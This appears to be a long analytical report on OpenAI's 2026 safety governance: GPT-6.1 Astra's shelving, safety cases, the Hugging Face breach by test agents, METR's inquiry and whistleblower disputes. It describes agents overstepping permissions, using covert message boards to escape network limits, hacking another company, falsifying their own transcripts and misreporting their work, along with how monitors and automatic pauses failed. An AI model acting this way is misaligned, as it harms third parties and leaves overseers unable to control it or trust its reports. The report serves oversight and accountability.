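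OpenAI does not say in any of these posts what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision. The public can see the test results and the release, but not whether anyone objected in between.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved in September

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Most of the detail comes from a Wall Street Journal interview, relayed by other outlets, with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done.

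Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe, but it was better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that respects its limits and one that pushes through obstacles. These accounts give no scores, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the model was.

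When OpenAI described its process on 18 November, it named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This confirms the decision and the general reason for it, but the source for the specific findings is still Jain's interview.

The framework's thresholds would not have caught this problem, because they measure a model's capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra's faults are in how it tends to behave. Such faults matter under the framework only at the next step, when staff have to show that a dangerous model has adequate safeguards. One accepted argument is that the model reliably follows instructions, which staff could hardly claim about GPT-6.1 Astra. It is unclear, though, whether OpenAI reached its decision this way. It may have applied a separate standard for products.

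### Safety standards or public pressure?

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would slow or stop when its safeguards fell short, "as we have done before". The two decisions show that warnings can reach OpenAI's leaders and that the leaders sometimes act on them. They are much weaker evidence of what the leaders would do without a scandal. By late September OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, an experimental model that had accessed an Australian health database, and an agent that had got past its network restrictions. It would have been very awkward for the company to release a model that its own staff had found worse at staying within its limits.

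Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab sincerely committed to safety would have shelved such a model with probability 95%, and that a lab concerned only with its reputation would have done so with probability 80% in a month like that. Someone who began with even odds between the two should move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, in favour of the sincere lab. In a quiet month, when the second lab might have shelved the model only 20% of the time, they should move to about 83% after the same decision.

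OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong new model. Customers dislike agents that overstep their instructions and misreport their work, so shelving the model was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI had more to lose by holding back GPT-6 Astra, and it found a way to release that model within a month of the first warning.

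An earlier pause had less to do with public pressure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built for long tasks that, when staff used it, failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited use. These steps take time, so the pause probably began before the Hugging Face attack that month. It caused little disruption because only employees lost access, but it suggests that OpenAI's staff can pause a model without pressure from journalists.

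The next Critical rating did not prevent a release either. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model made to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that researchers had used it to find 81 serious unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which the browser's maker has begun to fix. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks. Selling such a model to defenders may well be right, but a Critical rating at OpenAI now mostly determines who gets a model and under what controls. A reader of the 2025 framework might have expected the rating to stop the work for longer.

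### Safety cases

All these decisions depended on judging whether many separate test results together showed that a model was safe enough. A safety case sets out that judgement so that others can check it. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them for decisions about developing and deploying AI.

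A safety case starts with a claim, for example that an agent in a certain RL run will not damage computers outside the lab. The argument might be that the agent rarely tries to leave its test environment, that a monitor stops most attempts, and that the network blocks most of the rest. Evidence supports each step, such as tests that tempt the agent to leave and staged attacks on the network.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent tries to leave in 10% of difficult tasks, the monitor misses 10% of attempts, and the network fails to block 10% of those. If the layers fail independently, the agent gets out in 0.1% of difficult tasks. But if an agent that tries to leave also hides its reasoning, the monitor might miss half of its attempts, and the figure rises to 0.5%. Someone reading separate test reports could easily overlook this connection. A safety case should state the assumption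 of independence as a step that critics can challenge.

On 28 September, the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that standard an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training data for tasks that reward cheating, measuring how often a model recognises a test, blocking progress above a set level, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

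The best-known objection to safety cases is that a well-organised argument can persuade without being sound. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case, completed the year before, had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and should instead look for ways it could fail.

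This objection is serious, but it applies at least as much to the informal judgements that a safety case would replace. The argument in Anthropic's February report did not establish its conclusion, and METR could point to the gap because Anthropic had written the steps down. The danger is greatest when nobody has the job of looking for such gaps. A lab could pay a second team to write the case against continuing, and send both that and the safety case to the board.

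In nuclear power, the operator writes the safety case, and in Britain a public regulator judges it. A lab acting alone has no such regulator. Under the existing framework, OpenAI's advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to, and the chief executive decides. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. If its own executives also judge them, a training run could continue based on a safety case written by people who want it to continue and approved by someone who would lose by stopping it.

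## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: early warnings that did not reach those in charge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left one another messages on an internal server, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

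### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Most of the dates come from a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August. The table places each missed warning on the five steps from the start of this report: noticing, recording, understanding, passing up and acting.

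| Date | Event | Who knew | Step that failed | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody | Noticing | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | That team | Recording, understanding or passing up | 54 |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the message board and let the test continue | On-call staff | Understanding or acting | 22 |
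| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after the server fails | Leaders of incident response, who don't know about the message board | Understanding | 14 |

A warning was most useful while it could still protect Hugging Face, so the time left before the attack matters more than the time left before the alert. The team that saw the activity in late May had about 46 days before the attack, the staff on call in June had 14, and the leaders who dealt with the server in July had six.

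OpenAI doesn't identify the team that noticed the problem in May, or say whether anyone wrote it down or told a manager. In June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity in the research network, and responders correctly linked it to agents using the server as a message board. Yet the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report, which gives no reason. They may have thought suspicious network activity was normal in a hacking test.

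By 4 July the agents had overloaded the server, and it failed. The next day, responders discovered that an intruder had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the response, although on-call staff had known about the board for eight days by then. The information therefore seems to have been lost among the people who handle incidents, as well as between them and the researchers.

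The agents had a new message board and internet access by 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company again and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI's first public account credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate, but the discovery came six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

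### Half the facts in each place

The leaders who dealt with the server on 5 July treated it as an ordinary security incident and quickly found and closed the hole. The agents found another within days. If the leaders had known that agents had been cooperating and going online without permission since May, they would have had reason to ask why the agents were doing this and whether they would look for another hole.

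OpenAI's explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents. O-ring erosion at NASA had slipped through in a similar way. A shared log would have helped more than better categories. If the team in May and the staff on call in June had each entered two lines under the server's name, anyone searching for that name on 5 July would have found both entries.

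The delay also affected the model, because models keep learning during training. OpenAI later discovered that agents' attempts to share information through forbidden channels had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agents that set up the second message board had trained while the first one existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that, in some cases, training had also rewarded agents for succeeding by breaking into parts of their environment. If someone had acted on the warning in May, OpenAI could have corrected the training as well as the server.

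The leaders would probably have decided differently on 7 July if they had known all the facts. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test completely, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. This suggests that ignorance was a large part of the problem. But by then the agents had attacked another company and the public knew about it, which makes it much easier to decide to stop.

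### A warning that did reach executives

Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by e-mail that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story from September 2026, reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. In a quoted reply that didn't mention the e-mails, a spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and has since slowed some development.

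The executives had been told about the gap in monitoring that later kept them from learning of the message board, though not about the board itself, which may not have existed yet. OpenAI now lists this gap among the causes of the incident, because the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the tests in which the attack took place. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI decided against monitoring under commercial pressure, which is partly why the executives did not know about the board in the following months.

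The reporters saw messages, but their account warrants caution because the sources are unnamed, the article doesn't identify the executives, and The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and people later remember the one that came true. To judge how bad this decision was, one would need to know how many similar e-mails these executives received and what happened to the others.

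Outsiders also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Security analyst Patrick Wardle reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats on a compromised device, and his report sat in OpenAI's official system until he wrote to friends at the company and to its head of security. They responded well, but someone without friends at OpenAI would have waited longer.

David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. This is one person's opinion, but it fits what happened in the first week of July, when OpenAI repaired the server and restarted the tests two days after opening the incident.

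### Pausing by default

OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs had contributed to the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, it wrote that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that staff had enough information to act.

OpenAI promised a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so it would have covered what the team saw in May. OpenAI also said it would specify which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Whoever allowed the tests to resume on 7 July should have been responsible for asking whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

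Other changes rely less on people's initiative. OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning and actions of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in RL training or tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

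The default pause reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the staff on call let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule they would need a sufficient reason to continue, and doubt would count in favour of stopping, unlike on the evening before Challenger's launch. Staff would also have less need to understand a warning before acting on it. Not knowing what a message board for agents might lead to would have been enough reason to pause the test in June.

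Much depends on what counts as a false alert. The June alert correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the staff apparently thought it didn't matter. If "false" can mean "real but harmless", the same people could reach the same conclusion in 20 minutes. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and somebody has to decide which ones those are. The rule would be stronger if responders who dismissed an alert had to record which permitted activity explained it, and a colleague checked a sample of these records.

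False alarms are the main cost. Suppose that pausing a large run costs $200,000 in idle computers and lost time, and that an attack on another company costs $50 million. (Both figures are invented.) A pause is then worthwhile if its chance of preventing an attack is above 0.4%, so the lab should accept up to 249 unnecessary pauses for each useful one. But if responders receive 40 severe alerts a week and can dismiss 90% of them in time, they will pause four runs a week, at a cost of about $42 million a year. The rule would pay for itself only if it prevented almost one attack a year.

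Staff might also start dismissing alerts without reading them, long before the lab reached 249 unnecessary pauses. Less disruptive pauses would reduce both problems. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for a different model that pauses a single session and asks the user to look, then lets the user continue if nothing is wrong. A false alarm then takes only a few minutes to clear. A lab that can freeze one agent without stopping the thousands running beside it can reasonably do so whenever it is unsure.

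OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this attack, and the next one may look different. A day is also not long if the people paged are unsure what the alert means, though with the 30-minute rule it should be enough.

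On 20 September, after the new arrangements were in place, a model in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. But the automatic stop mechanism failed, and engineers did not stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

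Noticing the problem took minutes instead of weeks, but acting on it took roughly two hours longer than the 30-minute rule allows. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. A practice run might have exposed the fault, but OpenAI had given safety drills a lower priority in its 2025 framework. The company then paused training for its most capable models, its second pause of the summer (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

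While searching its older records, OpenAI found further cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. The company had also taken 84 days to notify the Australian agency whose health database its agents had accessed. The missed warnings about Hugging Face were therefore one of several lapses, although faster alerts now make some of these delays less likely.

### Six days inside OpenAI

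OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the attack while its own investigation was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at its offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They first visited for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and for two more in mid-August, after they objected that the data were incomplete.

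The investigators received the agents' 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included their unedited reasoning. No one could read all this in six days, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". One of the agents used for the analysis had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this.

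This matters more because the agents' records were unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring system would read those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful falsifications, all small. To know what its agents did, a lab therefore needs a record that the agents cannot edit.

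METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, compared with over 100 in their private version for OpenAI. The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

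The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. This disclosure matters, but it doesn't suggest that anything in the report is wrong.

The bigger limitation is the scope OpenAI set for Wijk and colleagues. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The six-day inquiry could therefore establish how the agents behaved, but not who at OpenAI had noticed them in May or why the staff on call let the test continue in June. The public depends on OpenAI for those facts. Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication, and checking it was not part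 of their task.

Critics objected to these terms almost at once. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" and pointed out that OpenAI had missed chances to spot the activity since late May. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that the company's own report includes nothing of its employees' reasoning. This objection is strong, because the technical report describes in great detail what the agents were doing on 27 June but gives only one sentence to the human decision that let them continue. The staff on call need better training if they thought the activity was harmless, but training will not help if they knew it was dangerous and feared delaying a test.

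METR's own standard for such inquiries is much higher. Soon after the attack became public, it proposed that outside investigators should be able to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. Wijk and colleagues defend the inquiry on similar grounds. They consider it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, and they credit OpenAI with answering questions and supplying more data whenever they asked.

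Both sides have a point. In six days the investigators produced a much fuller picture of the agents than the public would otherwise have had, and they persuaded OpenAI to fill gaps in its data. It was a good first inquiry, and its limits will be a problem only if no second one follows. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, overseen by its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could settle much of what remains unanswered by talking to three people: the leader of the team that saw the messages in May, the person on call on 27 June, and the person who approved the restart on 7 July. Publishing their answers would help other labs more than another description of the attack.

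Public authorities may obtain employees' messages before METR does because, unlike METR, they can demand them without the company's consent. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and that several other states asked the company to preserve documents.

Staff may also be more guarded by the time anyone asks them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, an employee who saw something odd in May now has reason to doubt that it is safe to discuss it with an outsider.

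## Channels for staff to raise concerns, from the 2024 Right to Warn letter to the 2026 dismissals

Two years before OpenAI dismissed the three safety employees, its staff had reason to think that speaking out could cost them money. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

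Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents containing such terms, including some that Altman had signed. His signatures don't prove he knew about the clause, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that their equity was safe and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

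Former employees can usually talk most freely about a lab, because they no longer need a promotion or a manager's goodwill. OpenAI's agreement gave departing employees a new reason to stay silent.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns both inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was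 legal.

The letter made four requests of AI companies.

| Request | OpenAI's position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no threats to vested equity | Mostly met in May 2024, before the letter |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met by an anonymous hotline that OpenAI runs itself |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public, provided trade secrets stay protected | Staff criticise the company openly, but its limits on contact with outsiders are in dispute |
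| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Not met |

The signatories of the Right to Warn letter accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. The hotline, the Integrity Line, had opened in April 2024, according to OpenAI's short history of its channels (2026). But its reports go to OpenAI's own staff, and the signatories had asked for a way to reach people outside management.

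In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites a Washington Post story. That October, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, a three-page document that dealt mainly with suspected misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). The Right to Warn letter, the news coverage and the SEC complaint probably all contributed to its publication, but nobody can separate their effects.

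### Who receives a report, and who answers it

Other labs were slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. In a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said their policies were private, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published part of its policy a month later. At that point Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI staff and campaigns for labs to publish these policies.

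The current OpenAI (2026) policy, which dates from January, treats an "AI Safety Concern" separately from misconduct, so an employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report? | The Compliance team, which also manages the anonymous hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
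| Who looks into it? | Compliance, with experts on the subject | The same officer |
| Does the reporter hear back? | Misconduct: acknowledgement within two working days and an update within 30. Safety concern: notice when the review ends, with no deadline | AIWI's review mentions no guaranteed reply |
| Is lawful but dangerous conduct covered? | Yes | Anonymously, only if it may breach the company's safety framework. Other concerns go to an open forum or an emergency alert system |

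Suppose the tester with the odd logs uses OpenAI's hotline. Compliance would check whether the right people are making the release decision with enough information. That would help if a summary had hidden the tester's doubts from them. But under the policy this check is not a formal investigation, and Compliance can close the case once it finds that the right people have decided or are deciding. It could do so even if those people knew about the odd logs and misjudged them.

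Compliance may also choose to pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that an employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal to that committee. AIWI credits OpenAI with at least partly addressing eight of its 13 recommendations and calls the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier lab. It also praises the deadlines for replies, although OpenAI lists them only for misconduct reports, not for safety concerns.

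At Anthropic, the tester would first have to decide whether a misleading test breaches the safety framework. A flawed risk report might well breach it. But the anonymous channel is less useful for someone who thinks the framework itself is too weak. Anthropic has also dropped its unconditional promise to hold back inadequately protected models, and breaking that promise would have been one of the clearest breaches for staff to report.

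The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves each risk report together with the chief executive, so an employee who thinks a report is wrong would be reporting it to one of the two people who approved it. In the version that AIWI reviewed, a complaint about the officer went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. The officer and the president may both be fair, but a nervous employee has no way to know that. Anthropic says a February 2026 update added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The company also promises to monitor how well its reporting system works, which AIWI says no other frontier lab had publicly done.

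Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. It also bans retaliation against those employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, whether to the authorities or to a colleague who can act on it. Developers must give them a notice of their rights every year. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

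AIWI claims on its campaign page to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. AIWI has an interest in that conclusion, but a lab could check it in an afternoon by asking 50 employees where they would send a warning.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several employees and asked three of them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected the three of telling Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate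 the Hugging Face attack, about its model designs. Some of their chats with him on the private messaging app Signal were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI first said that the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Its longer statement on 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them, or ever dismissed anyone, for raising safety concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did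 not disclose the specific violations.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He says the company told him orally, without giving details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He had messaged Greenblatt, who was working on the inquiry with METR, on both the company's chat system and Signal. Korbak believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

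Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He had written a proposal for labs to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. By his account, he had permission to share it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

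Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October, says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

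All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company or leaking to The Information. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed others for raising concerns. It would be just as useful to know whether the company had kept anyone who broke the same rules but had not criticised it. If many engineers used Signal with outside contacts and kept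 their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would be much more plausible.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two such cases are consistent with OpenAI using leaks as a pretext, but also with it punishing leaks strictly, since safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do.

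### Confidentiality and candour

Labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor who learned how Astra works could copy it, and a hostile government could use an employee's description of a model's defences to steal it. Secrecy can also serve safety. The three researchers wrote that the Astra story damaged their effort to persuade labs not to build models with hidden reasoning, presumably because a lab that thinks its rivals have already started will be slower to promise not to build them.

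The same fact can be both a secret and a safety concern. If a new design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, the automated monitors that read its reasoning will miss more. An outside evaluator can't judge how serious this is without knowing something about the design, which is what a lab most wants to protect. Removing the secrets from a document may therefore also remove the safety warning.

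OpenAI's written policy does not resolve this. It protects staff who report to outside authorities such as regulators, the police or Congress, but METR and Redwood are private organisations. The policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct. Someone who discussed work with an evaluator on Signal could therefore have broken a published rule even if every message was harmless. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that they followed the norms of the time.

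Disappearing messages made the dispute almost impossible to settle, because OpenAI can't check what they contained and the researchers can't use them to prove their innocence. Sutskever's disappearing e-mails in 2023 had the same drawback. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice, and they protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. If OpenAI had given Korbak an approved private channel, with a copy that the board's safety committee could open in a dispute, both sides would now have evidence.

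Clearer rules would also help the staff who remain. Anthropic's October agreement with METR encourages employees to share information but excludes some categories, including model architectures. This keeps some important facts from the evaluators, but employees can tell what they may share. At OpenAI, Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but some of them probably are afraid. Employees who see three colleagues escorted out without a public explanation cannot tell what the offence was, so they may avoid anything that could have been the reason.

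### Evidence from other industries

The largest study of internal reporting gives some reason to think that these channels are worth having. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examined more than a million reports from employees of publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also supplies Anthropic's anonymous reporting tool. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's use of the system, roughly the step from average to the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

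The correlation between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A company whose managers listen may receive more reports because staff trust it, and fewer lawsuits because those managers treat people well. In that case, installing the same hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. Stubben and Welch adjusted for many differences between companies, but managers' willingness to listen is hard to measure. Lawsuits are also a poor stand-in for the harms at issue in AI, because they usually follow an injury, whereas a lab needs to hear about a danger before it causes one.

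The number of reports is also hard to interpret on its own. A lab with 10 serious problems whose staff report every one receives 10 reports, and so does a lab with 40 whose staff report a quarter of them. A second source can help distinguish the two cases. If auditors independently find eight problems, two of which staff had already reported, the reporting rate is about 25%, which suggests about 40 problems in all (10 × 8/2). The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and too low if auditors and staff tend to notice the same obvious faults, but it is still more useful to a board than the count alone.

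AIWI cites two SEC figures that are a better argument for anonymity than for avoiding internal channels. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, and people who had done so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would suffer retaliation about six times as often as the rest ((95/75)/(5/25)). But the figures probably describe different groups, and an employer often doesn't know that someone has gone to the SEC, so it can't retaliate. Anonymity is also limited in a lab, because if only three people have read a set of logs, a report about those logs nearly identifies its author.

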